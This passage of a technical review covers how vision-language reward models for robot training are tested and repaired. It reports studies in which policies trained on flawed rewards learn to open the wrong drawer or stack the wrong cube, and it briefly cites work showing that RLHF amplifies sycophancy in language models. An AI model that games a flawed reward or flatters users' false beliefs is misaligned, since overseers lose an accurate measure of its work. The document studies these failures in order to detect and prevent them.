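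RoboValue also tests whether a score reflects the outcome of a correction. Human operators controlled the robots remotely to produce matching executions that begin with the same kind of error. The robot then continues without correcting the error, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. The score should fall when the error occurs and should not recover if the robot makes no correction. During any attempted correction, the score should rise, then keep rising if the attempt succeeds or fall if it fails.

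An execution counts as a pass only if every stage has the right trend. If each trend were a coin toss, the average pass rate would be about 17%. Robometer reached 25%, GPT-6.1 Sol 33% and the larger Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model 39%, the highest result. Several models, including Flora-Rewarder, got the trend right for the attempt more often than for its failure. The test is strict, and one of its rules is debatable, because a model that correctly predicted early on that a correction would fail, and so did not raise its score, would not pass.

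ReSTEP, another benchmark from October 2026, focuses on when setbacks occur. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,156 executions of two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and marked the frames in which something went wrong. Every execution ends in success, so the benchmark adds no test of wrong objects or destinations. It does show that the method used to turn a model's predictions into one number can hide a setback. On the bottle task, taking the median of the model's predicted progress distribution gave an average error of 0.060. Choosing the peak closest to the previous estimate reduced the error to 0.033 with the same model and predictions.

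### A crossed test

These benchmarks test task features one at a time. A score can pass an object contrast and a destination contrast by giving separate credit for each, as the additive reward in the two-by-two test does. The contrasts do not show how much credit the score gives for the correct destination when the object is wrong. Measuring that requires varying both conditions independently in the same scene.

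Suppose that a scene has a box, a can and two baskets. A researcher records four executions, one for each combination of object and basket, with the same camera and the same final arm pose. There are four matching instructions, and the evaluator scores every video under every instruction. The scores below are invented:

| Video | "Box, left" | "Box, right" | "Can, left" | "Can, right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
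| Box in left basket | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Box in right basket | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Can in left basket | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Can in right basket | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Each video matches one instruction completely, one in the object only, one in the basket only and one in neither. The four scores of each type average 0.8 for a full match, 0.5 for the object only, 0.3 for the basket only and 0.2 for neither. A correct basket therefore adds 0.3 when the object is right and 0.1 when it is wrong. The interaction is the difference between these gains, (0.8 − 0.5) − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.2.

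Using all four instructions matters because no two recordings are identical. In this example, every score for the video with the box in the right basket is 0.1 too low, perhaps because the arm partly hides the basket, and every score for the can in the right basket is 0.1 too high. The first column alone would give an interaction of 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.4, twice the correct value. To see why the full table avoids this error, write the score of video *v* under instruction *s* as

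$$R_{vs} = a_v + b_s + m(o,d)$$

Here $a_v$ is the effect of the video, $b_s$ is the effect of the instruction's wording, and *m* depends only on whether the object *o* and the destination *d* match. Each of the four averages contains every video once and every instruction once, so the video and wording effects add the same amount to all four and cancel out of the interaction.

If the remaining noise in each score is independent with a standard deviation of σ, the interaction estimated from one scene has a standard error of σ, compared with 2σ with only one instruction. With σ = 0.1, averaging over 25 scenes would reduce the standard error to 0.02. That requires 100 recordings and 400 scores. RRM-Bench-1K and RoboValue each have more than 100 test videos.

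The researcher can add a swap test, with both baskets full, to test binding as well. One video ends with the box on the left and the can on the right, and the other ends with the objects exchanged. When the instruction describes one of these arrangements, the matching video should score higher.

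## Training a policy against the reward to find the features it ignores

Contrast tests and crossed tests use videos that a researcher has chosen. A policy in training generates its own executions and learns to produce more of whatever scores highly, even behavior that was rare at first, like the robot on one knee in the earlier example.

### What fixed videos miss

Some evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy on fixed videos predicts how well training will go. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy, and the more accurate models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But most of these models were checkpoints from different stages of the same kind of training, so the correlation is less informative about two finished models that make the same number of mistakes but different kinds.

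False rewards can do more harm than missed ones, because a policy can learn to repeat any failure that the model rewards. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two in simulated games and found that false rewards lowered the agents' final scores more. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a simulated assembly task using only a VLM's verdicts. The VLM often classified attempts as successful too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

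The failures that a reward model has to recognise also change as the policy improves. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, had a simulated robot place a cube in a tray while a VLM judged the final image. They trained the policy only on successes confirmed by the simulator, so the VLM's judgments did not affect it. The trained policy succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the untrained one. One common failure was leaving the cube hanging in the gripper. The VLM accepted 31.1% of these failures from the untrained policy but 50.0% from the trained one, because a larger share of the trained policy's hanging cubes were below the tray's rim, which hid the gap under the cube from the low camera.

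In a separate test, the VLM accepted none of 160 images with the cube above the rim but 148 of 160 with the cube below it. The original test set contained only images with the cube above the rim, so the VLM had looked faultless. The trained policy was still safer overall, since accepted failures of this type fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of executions. The result comes from one VLM, one task and one camera. More than half of the rise in acceptance also appeared when Guan and colleagues refitted the policy to all its attempts rather than only the successes, so policy improvement explains only part of the rise.

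### Opening the wrong drawer

If the policy never succeeds, as in the assembly task, anyone who measures true success will notice. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that is easier to overlook because success rises at the same time.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the robot opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and does not complete the task, the execution counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator measures how far each drawer is open, while the reward model receives only eight camera frames and the instruction.

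The initial policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it against several frozen rewards, using 5,040 executions per training run. The first reward was Robometer's estimated probability, at the last frame, that the task was complete. A control reward used the true opening of the middle drawer. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

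| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals are about 3 to 5 points either side, so the small rise in the last row could be chance, but the rises under the learned rewards are too large for that. Three more runs each for Robometer and true completion brought the total to eight per reward, and every Robometer run raised wrong-drawer openings by more than any completion run did. All these runs used the same initial policy, cabinet and algorithm, so the reward caused the difference.

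The success rate also includes some executions in which the robot opened the wrong drawer as well as the right one. Over the eight Robometer runs, the success rate rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from executions in which the robot opened both drawers. With the true completion reward, such executions accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

Robometer's published recipe did no better. It penalizes the policy for each time step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the execution once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer executions, 89% of wrong-drawer failures reached this threshold, but only 73% of successes did. The failures also reached it earlier, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for the successes. Ending early avoids further penalties, so the recipe could reward the wrong drawer more than the right one.

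Results from a second drawer layout, with a different initial policy, help explain how successes and wrong-drawer failures can rise together. Luo and colleagues compared executions from the same random seeds before and after training with Robometer. Among 2,560 pairs, 302 executions that had achieved neither outcome became successes, and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 went from success to wrong-drawer failure, and 50 went the other way. Training mostly converted attempts that did little into attempts that opened some drawer.

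The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm with a matching cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The two trained groups differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer openings, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, but by only 2.5 points in success, which could easily be chance. Someone who recorded only successes on this robot could not have told the two rewards apart. As Zhang and colleagues note, a better policy does not by itself show that the reward measures progress faithfully.

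Robometer can also work well. Its developers, Liang and colleagues, used it to train a real robot and raised success on one task from 20% to 85%. They report that the policy learned to avoid moving the wrong object. The results may differ because drawers in a cabinet look alike and differ mainly in position, while separate objects usually differ in appearance too. Neither study tested this explanation.

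### Changing the drawer named in the instruction

Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 executions, keeping the frames the same but changing the instructions, to test whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names. The table gives the average scores.

| Instruction | Middle drawer opened | Wrong-drawer failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| "Open the top drawer" | 0.747 | 0.602 |
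| "Open the bottom drawer" | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| "Pick up the cup" | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer's scores collapse when the instruction describes a different action, so the model does use the instruction. Naming the top drawer should have reversed the order of the executions that opened the middle drawer and those that opened the top drawer, but it raised the score of the middle-drawer executions. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong group higher under the top-drawer instruction, giving the middle-drawer executions 4.91 and the top-drawer executions 4.83 on its scale from 1 to 5.

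The top-drawer comparison is slightly unfair, because that drawer starts partly open and some of the successful executions opened it further. The bottom-drawer instruction avoids this problem. Neither group was defined by opening the bottom drawer, yet both got their highest average under that instruction. Both models appear to recognise a drawer being opened, but not which drawer it is. This fits the result on the RoboValue benchmark, where Robometer barely beat chance when the instruction named a different object.

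With these averages, subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one would make the reward favour the wrong drawer. The result would be 0.679 − 0.747 = −0.068 for the correct drawer and 0.619 − 0.602 = 0.017 for the wrong one. To correct the reward, Luo and colleagues instead recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene.

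### How a good average hides the error

A common measure of a reward model's accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

On the initial policy's executions, Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.850. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, with a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.63, so it may have been no better than guessing, while against all other failures it was 0.914.

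The overall figure is an average of these two. Every comparison pairs a success with either a wrong-drawer failure or another failure, so each type of failure counts in proportion to how common it is. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

With 17.2% successes, failures make up 82.8% of the executions. Wrong-drawer failures make up 14.1% of the executions, so λ = 14.1/82.8 ≈ 0.17. The average is then

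$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first term would be zero, but the overall AUROC would still be about 0.76. Something close to this happened with the second drawer layout. Across the executions from before, during and after training, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC against wrong-drawer failures was 0.372, which means these failures usually outscored successes. Of the 16 executions that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-drawer failures.

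An AUROC for each type of failure would reveal the problem. But it would not show whether training makes a given failure more common, because that depends on more than how the failure's reward compares with the reward for success.

### Which outcomes become more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard idealised model of training. The policy maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Let π(τ) be the probability that the policy produces execution τ, π₀(τ) the same probability for the initial policy, and *r*(τ) the reward. The quantity to maximise is

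$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,r(\tau) - \beta \sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the optimisation is weak.

To find the best policy, define a reweighted version of the initial one:

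$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives *r* = β log(π_β/π₀) + β log *Z*. Substituting that into the first formula cancels π₀ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π_β. The best policy therefore multiplies the initial probability of each execution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

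Now consider an outcome *c*, such as opening the wrong drawer, that initially has probability $p_0(c)$. When β is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately 1 + *r*/β. Averaging this over the executions with outcome *c*, and dividing by the average over all executions, gives

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right]$$

Here $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ is the mean reward over all the initial policy's executions. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs.

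For the drawer task, Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Setting β = 1 for illustration gives these shares:

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean reward | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 22.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 18.2% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 59.1% |

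A wrong-drawer failure can become more common during training if it outscores the average attempt, even if it scores lower than a success. The average is low because most failures achieve very little. Training raised the mean Robometer score by only about 0.12, to roughly 0.44, so if wrong-drawer openings still scored about 0.61, they remained well above average when training stopped.

Gentler optimisation therefore slows the problem without solving it. On the second layout, wrong-drawer failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 10, 20, 30 and 40 rounds of training. Stopping early would have limited this increase but also given up part of the gain in success.

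The model can estimate the size of the changes as well as their direction. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 initial executions until their mean score had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures, compared with average rises of 10.0 and 10.2 in the eight Robometer runs. The estimates were less accurate elsewhere. On the second layout, success rose by 8.4 points, compared with a predicted 4.1. Reweighting only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, whereas training can also create new behaviour.

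Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. Suppose every success scores 0.64, while a tenth of wrong-drawer failures score 0.90 and the other failures score 0.58. The failures average only 0.61. But at β = 0.02, an execution that scores 0.90 gets about 440,000 times as much extra weight as a success, so nearly every execution ends at the wrong drawer. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about rare language-model answers with very high rewards.

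Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler experiment, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences that determined its movements. In one run against Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 executions and successes fell from 12 to 4. Across 26 settings of this simpler experiment, including other tasks and rewards, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89.

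### Two cubes and three placements

The second task tested predictions made before training. The robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and a second cube serves as a decoy. The initial policy chooses a cube mainly by its position. If it takes more cubes from the second position, it takes fewer from the first, so wrong stacks replace correct ones. The relevant comparison is therefore between the mean rewards of wrong and correct stacks, leaving out attempts that stack nothing.

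With a decoy that was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave stacks these average scores:

| Stacked cube | From the first position | From the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy (wrong) | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Bright red target (correct) | 0.55 | 0.73 |

This two-by-two table is like the earlier ones, except that one feature, the cube's starting position, is irrelevant to the task. The instruction does not mention it, yet moving the cube from the first position to the second adds 0.15 to 0.18 to the score, while stacking the correct cube adds only 0.03 to 0.06. The interaction is 0.73 − 0.67 − 0.55 + 0.52 = 0.03, so the score is close to a sum of separate contributions from the two features.

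Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three placements:

- With the target first and the near-red decoy second, the wrong stack scores higher, at 0.67 against 0.55. They predicted more wrong stacks, and training raised them from 20% to 69%.
- With the two cubes swapped, the correct stack scores higher, at 0.73 against 0.52. They predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0%.
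- With the target first and training on both the near-red decoy and a blue one, wrong stacks average about 0.45 and correct ones 0.67. They again predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to 0%.

Success reached 84–88% in the second and third placements, but the first placement shows that the policy could succeed by following the bonus for position. A researcher who had tried only the second placement would probably have concluded that Robometer distinguishes the two reds well enough to train a policy.

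In the third result, wrong stacks disappeared even in the scenes with the near-red decoy, although the target was in the same position as in the first placement. Robometer scores blue stacks very low, and the policy chooses one position for both kinds of scene, so adding scenes with a blue decoy made the first position more rewarding overall. This changed what the policy learned, but Robometer was no better at telling the two reds apart.

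These results also show how much the rule depends on choosing the right comparison. In the second placement, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and all executions averaged 0.34. Comparing wrong stacks with the overall average, as on the drawer task, would have predicted that they would increase, but they disappeared completely.

### A check before training

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's executions, Luo and colleagues turn it into a check that users can make before training:

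1. Run the initial policy on the evaluation scenes.
2. Sort the executions into successes, wrong-object failures and all remaining failures.
3. Compute the proposed reward for each one.
4. Compare the mean reward of the wrong-object failures with that of the executions they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check took between 120 and 512 executions in the studies, about a tenth or less of a training run. The labels can come from a simulator or, on a real robot, from a person watching the videos. In the initial policy's trials on the physical robot, Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures 0.59 on average, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning there too.

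RoboReward-8B also fails the check on the drawer task, with a mean of 0.95 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.79 overall. Robometer's recipe fails too, with means of 0.70 and 0.63. The prediction was correct in all nine studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of the nine predictions before training. But the nine results are not independent, because they cover only two simulated tasks and four of the studies share the same initial policy. Each reward had only one to eight training runs. The physical trials covered only the drawer task, with three trained policies per reward.

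The check can find only failures that the initial policy already produces and that someone has labelled. Many initial policies probably already produce wrong-object failures. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, reports that 38.4% of failed episodes in eleven instruction-following scenes involved only a distractor, and another 46.1% involved both the distractor and the target. *InstructMove* (2026) found that π0.5 often completed a lift on the wrong object. In 15 of 18 failures, the lifted object shared an obvious feature with the target, such as its colour or shape. A reward that checks only some of the features may score such an execution well above average because it looks like progress.

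The labels also have to be specific enough. In the tray experiment, a single label for all cubes left in the gripper would mix cases the VLM never accepted with cases it nearly always accepted. Using the policy's own executions does help, though, because about 31% of the untrained policy's hanging cubes were below the rim, and the staged test set had no such cases.

### Putting the other objects back

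A reward that fails the check has to change. Luo and colleagues change theirs in a simulator by removing the visible result of moving the wrong object. After an execution ends, they restore the simulator's state at each of the eight reward frames. They leave the robot and the objects named in the instruction as they were, return all other objects to their starting positions, and render the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction.

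If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer back in its original position, so the execution appears to have achieved little. The mean score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes stayed at 0.61. In the first cube placement, the mean score of wrong stacks fell from 0.67 to 0.01. The check therefore predicted no increase on either task.

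The table shows the outcomes after training, with two alternative rewards for comparison. Ranges cover separate training runs.

| Reward | Correct stacks (of 128) | Wrong stacks (of 128) | Correct drawer (of 512) | Wrong drawer (of 512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24 | 26 | 88 | 72 |
| Other objects put back | 102–106 | 0 | 159–162 | 72–92 |
| Rendered again without putting them back | 1–29 | 47–91 | 145 | 133 |
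| Zero if another object moved | – | – | 25 | 29 |

Re-rendering the frames alone did not help, so the benefit came from putting the objects back. On the physical robot, policies trained with the changed reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, versus 24.2% with the original Robometer reward. Success rates were about the same.

The last row of the table shows a simpler method that failed. It gives no reward if any object not named in the instruction moves by more than 1 mm. The drawers are close together, and 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes moved another drawer by more than that, so almost every success lost its reward and the policy had little left to learn from. Putting the other drawers back removes the credit for moving them without penalising a harmless nudge.

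The method needs a simulator during training and a reliable way to decide which objects the instruction names. It also fails to correct for some features the reward ignores. If a robot puts the correct cube on the wrong plate, the method leaves the cube there because the instruction names it, so a reward that ignores the destination will still give full credit.

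## Finding the cause of a failure by changing one part of the reward

Luo and colleagues put the other objects back before scoring, which changed only the frames that Robometer received. Compared with the original reward, this cut wrong-drawer failures by 8.3 percentage points and raised success by 4.1 points, about the same result as training on true completion. Because the model, instruction and training algorithm stayed the same, the improvement shows that the original reward was giving unwanted credit for the visible movement of the other drawer. Other repairs can also help identify the cause of a failure, as long as they change one thing at a time.

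### Five places where a feature can disappear

A task feature can fail to affect behaviour for five reasons. For each one, there is a change that would restore the feature's effect if that reason were the cause.

| Where the feature disappears | Change that would restore it |
|---|---|
| The camera does not show it | Add a view that does |
| The encoder drops it | Use another encoder, or supply the missing fact as text |
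| The score does not use it | Compute the score differently from the same encoder's output |
| The sentence does not state it | Add the condition to the sentence |
| The policy cannot achieve it | Make it easier to reach, for instance by starting the robot nearby |

The matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues added to CLIP is a change of the third kind, and its success with colour pairings suggests that the comparison was at fault. Fine-tuning in *MARVL* changed the encoder, but it may have helped in several ways at once, so it is weaker evidence about the cause. Giving flat feet to the humanoid that could not stand on one leg would test whether the problem was physical.

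Comparing the predicted reward with true success during training narrows down the cause of a failure. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that reach high "perceived success", meaning success according to the reward model, without achieving the task. The reward overrates what such a policy does, so the fault lies in the camera, encoder, score or sentence. If predicted reward and true success both stay low, the robot may be unable to do the task, or the reward may give it too little guidance. Training a copy of the policy on the true reward distinguishes between these explanations.

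Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, isolated the effect of a VLM's accuracy on learning. They gave simulated robots the true completion reward and added guidance learned from a VLM's preferences between pairs of images. On a door-opening task, the VLM agreed with the simulator on 48.5% of pairs, no better than giving the same answer every time. They then replaced the VLM with a program that answered correctly a fixed share of the time. Guidance clearly sped up learning once that share reached 60%, and more accurate answers generally helped more, so the VLM's poor judgments were limiting the robot's learning. Even when every answer was wrong, the robot eventually learned the task, because they added the guidance in a form that doesn't change which policy is best.

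Changing only one part can also mislead when a failure has two causes. If the camera hides a shelf and the sentence does not mention it, fixing either fault alone won't help. It is therefore better to keep each change in place while adding the next, then remove them one at a time. A repair also needs a control for its side effects, such as Luo and colleagues' test, which re-renders the frames without moving any objects.

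It is harder to tell whether a model failed to see a feature or failed to use it, since both faults produce a wrong answer from a clear picture. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, separate them for VLMs that answer questions about images. For each wrong answer, they try two changes:

- A stronger model describes the image without seeing the question, and the original model answers with the help of that description. If this works, the original model lacked visual information.
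- The original model writes the description, and the stronger model answers from it. If this works, the description contained enough information, and the original model failed to reason from it.

On the MME benchmark, better reasoning fixed more errors for two Qwen models, while better descriptions fixed more for Gemma 3 27B, so the cause of a failure depends on the model as well as the task. But the counts may overstate problems of perception. The test of perception uses two stronger models, each with the image shown and withheld, so the original model gets four attempts to correct its answer. On a question with four options, four random guesses would include the right answer 68% of the time. The test of reasoning allows only two attempts, and random guessing would succeed at most 44% of the time.

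### Describing the scene before grading it

A similar separation can produce a reward. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, begin with an example of what can go wrong when a model grades a video directly. They showed GPT-5.3 a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for unfolding it. The model wrote a program that scored the average change in pixels between frames, which rewards any movement. Their alternative, Describe and Assess, uses a VLM in three steps:

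1. The VLM reads the instruction, watches the video and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. Without the instruction, it describes what happens to those objects in each frame.
3. Without the video, it reads the instruction and the description, writes down what the finished task would look like, and grades each frame against that criterion.

Withholding the instruction in the second step is meant to stop the model from describing what it expects to see.

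Memmel and colleagues tested Describe and Assess on a real robot that had to put fruit in a bowl. The robot kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana and succeeded only 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of training with Describe and Assess, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which gave high scores for both objects, it succeeded 5% of the time. The new reward corrected a wrong-object failure, although a banana and an ice cream cone are much easier to tell apart than two drawers.

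They also recorded 54 executions of 14 new tasks. Using Gemini 3 Flash, Describe and Assess ranked the executions with a Kendall's τ of 0.67, compared with 0.44 for asking the same model directly and 0.56 for Robometer. As in one of the Robometer experiments, value-order correlation gave the opposite result, with direct questioning scoring 0.96 and Describe and Assess 0.91.

An ablation with Gemini 3.7 Flash shows what each part of the method contributes. It uses the failed, suboptimal and successful attempts that Liang and colleagues recorded to test Robometer. The figures are again Kendall's τ.

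| | Grade the video directly | Describe first, no object list | Describe first, with object list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written criterion | 0.486 | 0.343 | 0.546 |
| Written criterion | 0.561 | 0.457 | 0.626 |

The written criterion helped in every column. Describing the scene first made the ranking worse when the model had no list of objects, because the description often left out important objects or did not identify them clearly. With the list, the description added about 0.06 and the criterion about 0.08.

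The frames and the model's weights did not change, so this gain shows that the video contained enough information and that the model could extract it. But when asked only for a number, the model may not work out the state of each object and its distance from the robot, which the description prompt asks for. More time to think is unlikely to explain the gain, because Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.609 with Describe and Assess on a low thinking setting, compared with 0.499 for direct grading on a medium one. The grading prompt in Describe and Assess also forbids treating one object as another, a rule that a direct prompt could include too.

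A poor description is even weaker evidence that the encoder lost a feature. In Yang and colleagues' question-answering tests, models that answered from their own descriptions lost only 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. In the robot ablation, however, descriptions without an object list lowered τ by 0.14. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) likewise reports that prompting a model to separate perception from reasoning lowered its performance because the format was unfamiliar. The separation helped after training that rewarded accurate perception.

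Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that precise spatial relations are hard to put into words. Even when the words are precise, the score can be too high. In one test, the written criterion required 16.0 g of coffee, but the robot stopped at 14.8 g. The assessor correctly reported the shortfall but still gave a final score of 92%. A policy trained on this score would lose little reward by stopping early. The method also needs the whole recording and took 24 to 58 seconds per execution with four Gemini models, so it suits grading finished attempts better than guiding a moving robot.

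### Rewriting only the instruction

Gumbsch and colleagues kept the same model and changed the instruction it was given. In the assembly failure mentioned earlier, where the predicted reward rose but the robot never succeeded, the robot had to place a nut on a peg, and a VLM judged after every step whether it had finished. On clips from three successful demonstrations, the VLM with the original instruction accepted 5.3% of unfinished attempts but only 0.6% of finished ones, so the robot was more likely to earn a reward before finishing than after.

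Their method, Demo2Reward, searches for a better instruction before training begins. A second VLM sees a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the mistakes it caused, then proposes a new version. The method keeps the new version if it improves

$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}$$

The search runs for 100 rounds, from ten different starts. These are the results on the demonstration clips:

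| Task | Finished clips accepted, before → after | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The formula penalizes a false reward far more than a missed one. For the can, the original instruction scores 0.739 + 0.010 = 0.749, while an instruction that made the VLM reject everything would score 1.000. The final instruction scores only slightly more, 1.007. This explains why the search selected an instruction that lost most of the correct verdicts on the square nut.

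The zeros in the last column come from the same clips that guided the search, so policy training is the better test. With the VLM, camera and training algorithm unchanged, the new instructions raised success by up to 40 percentage points in simulation. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, success was 20 points higher after about 100 episodes and roughly matched the result of training on a hand-defined success test. Policies in these comparisons received the reward only at the end of each episode, so the results do not show whether the new nut instruction would have prevented the original failure, where the VLM gave a reward at every step.

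The results show that wording caused part of the problem, but they don't show that the original sentences had left something out. Some of the new instructions contain conditions that have nothing to do with the task. One requires a green dot near a coffee machine's spout, and another, for closing a box, requires the box to be off the table. A third describes a blue stick as red, apparently because that matches how the VLM interprets the image. Müller and Kudenko removed coloured markers from the same simulator to avoid distracting their VLM, and the green dot may be one of those markers. A policy could stop earning rewards if someone changed the markers, even though the task stayed the same.

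The search also cannot correct mistakes that never occur in the demonstrations. Every unfinished clip is the beginning of a successful attempt, so none shows the wrong object or destination. The original instruction for the can describes four containers and specifies the "corresponding" one. The new instruction requires only that the can be in "a compartment of the container", so a can in the wrong compartment would satisfy it.

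### Scoring steps and conditions separately

Separate scores can show which part of a task went wrong. Suppose a reward model gives 0.95 for choosing the red cube, 0.10 for reaching the left plate and 0.90 for releasing the cube. The average, 0.65, looks like reasonable progress, but the separate scores show that the problem was reaching the plate. Multiplying them gives 0.09, which is closer to a reward that requires every condition. Separate scores can identify the failure only if each depends on its own condition. A plate score that rises whenever the gripper opens, for example, is not a reliable measure of reaching the plate.

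Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, divide a task into stages instead of conditions. In their grid game, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They split an expert's run into 20 stages and label two images from each. A frozen CLIP model, with an added calculation that compares new images with the labelled ones, estimates the probability $p_n$ of each stage. The reward is

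$$r = \sum_{n=1}^{20} w_n\,p_n$$

where the weights $w_n$ rise from 0 to 19. Images unlike any of the labelled ones get no reward.

A policy trained on this reward reached nearly perfect success within a million steps. A CLIP reward for the final goal sentence failed. A weighted sum of CLIP rewards for the subgoal sentences also failed, so splitting the goal into subgoals was not enough. The labelled images probably explain much of the improvement, which suggests that CLIP's image embeddings distinguish stages that its image-text similarity scores do not.

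When a humanoid was trained to get up from the floor, the reward rose in the right order on new images, but the policy never learned the movement. Choi and colleagues suspect that some irrelevant poses looked enough like the labelled ones to earn rewards, and that the robot had too many possible movements to explore. The stage probabilities could help distinguish these explanations. If the model assigns a high probability to a late stage while the robot is still lying down, the reward is wrong. If the robot never gets beyond the first stage and the model classifies it correctly, exploration is the more likely problem.

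Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, train a model to write down the remaining steps before estimating progress. Other VLMs generate the training labels by dividing robot videos into steps. For a recording of *T* frames with *K* steps, a step that lasts $d_k$ frames gets the weight

$$w_k = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{K d_k}{T},\ 0.75,\ 1.25\right)$$

The clip function raises values below 0.75 to 0.75 and lowers values above 1.25 to 1.25. Each step's share of the progress is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If three steps take 80, 10 and 10 frames, their shares are 45%, 27% and 27%, so a long approach does not take up most of the scale. Within a step, progress rises with the amount of visual change.

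The written steps make it easier to see how the model understood an instruction. In one example, Feng and colleagues scored the same video against two instructions, one to put an apple in a basket and one to put it there and then move the basket. The progress curves differed, as they should. But writing out the steps improved success detection only after large-scale training on steps. Feng and colleagues measured success detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guesses. Written reasoning raised the full model's score from 0.76 to 0.79, but lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.59 when the model hadn't had that training.

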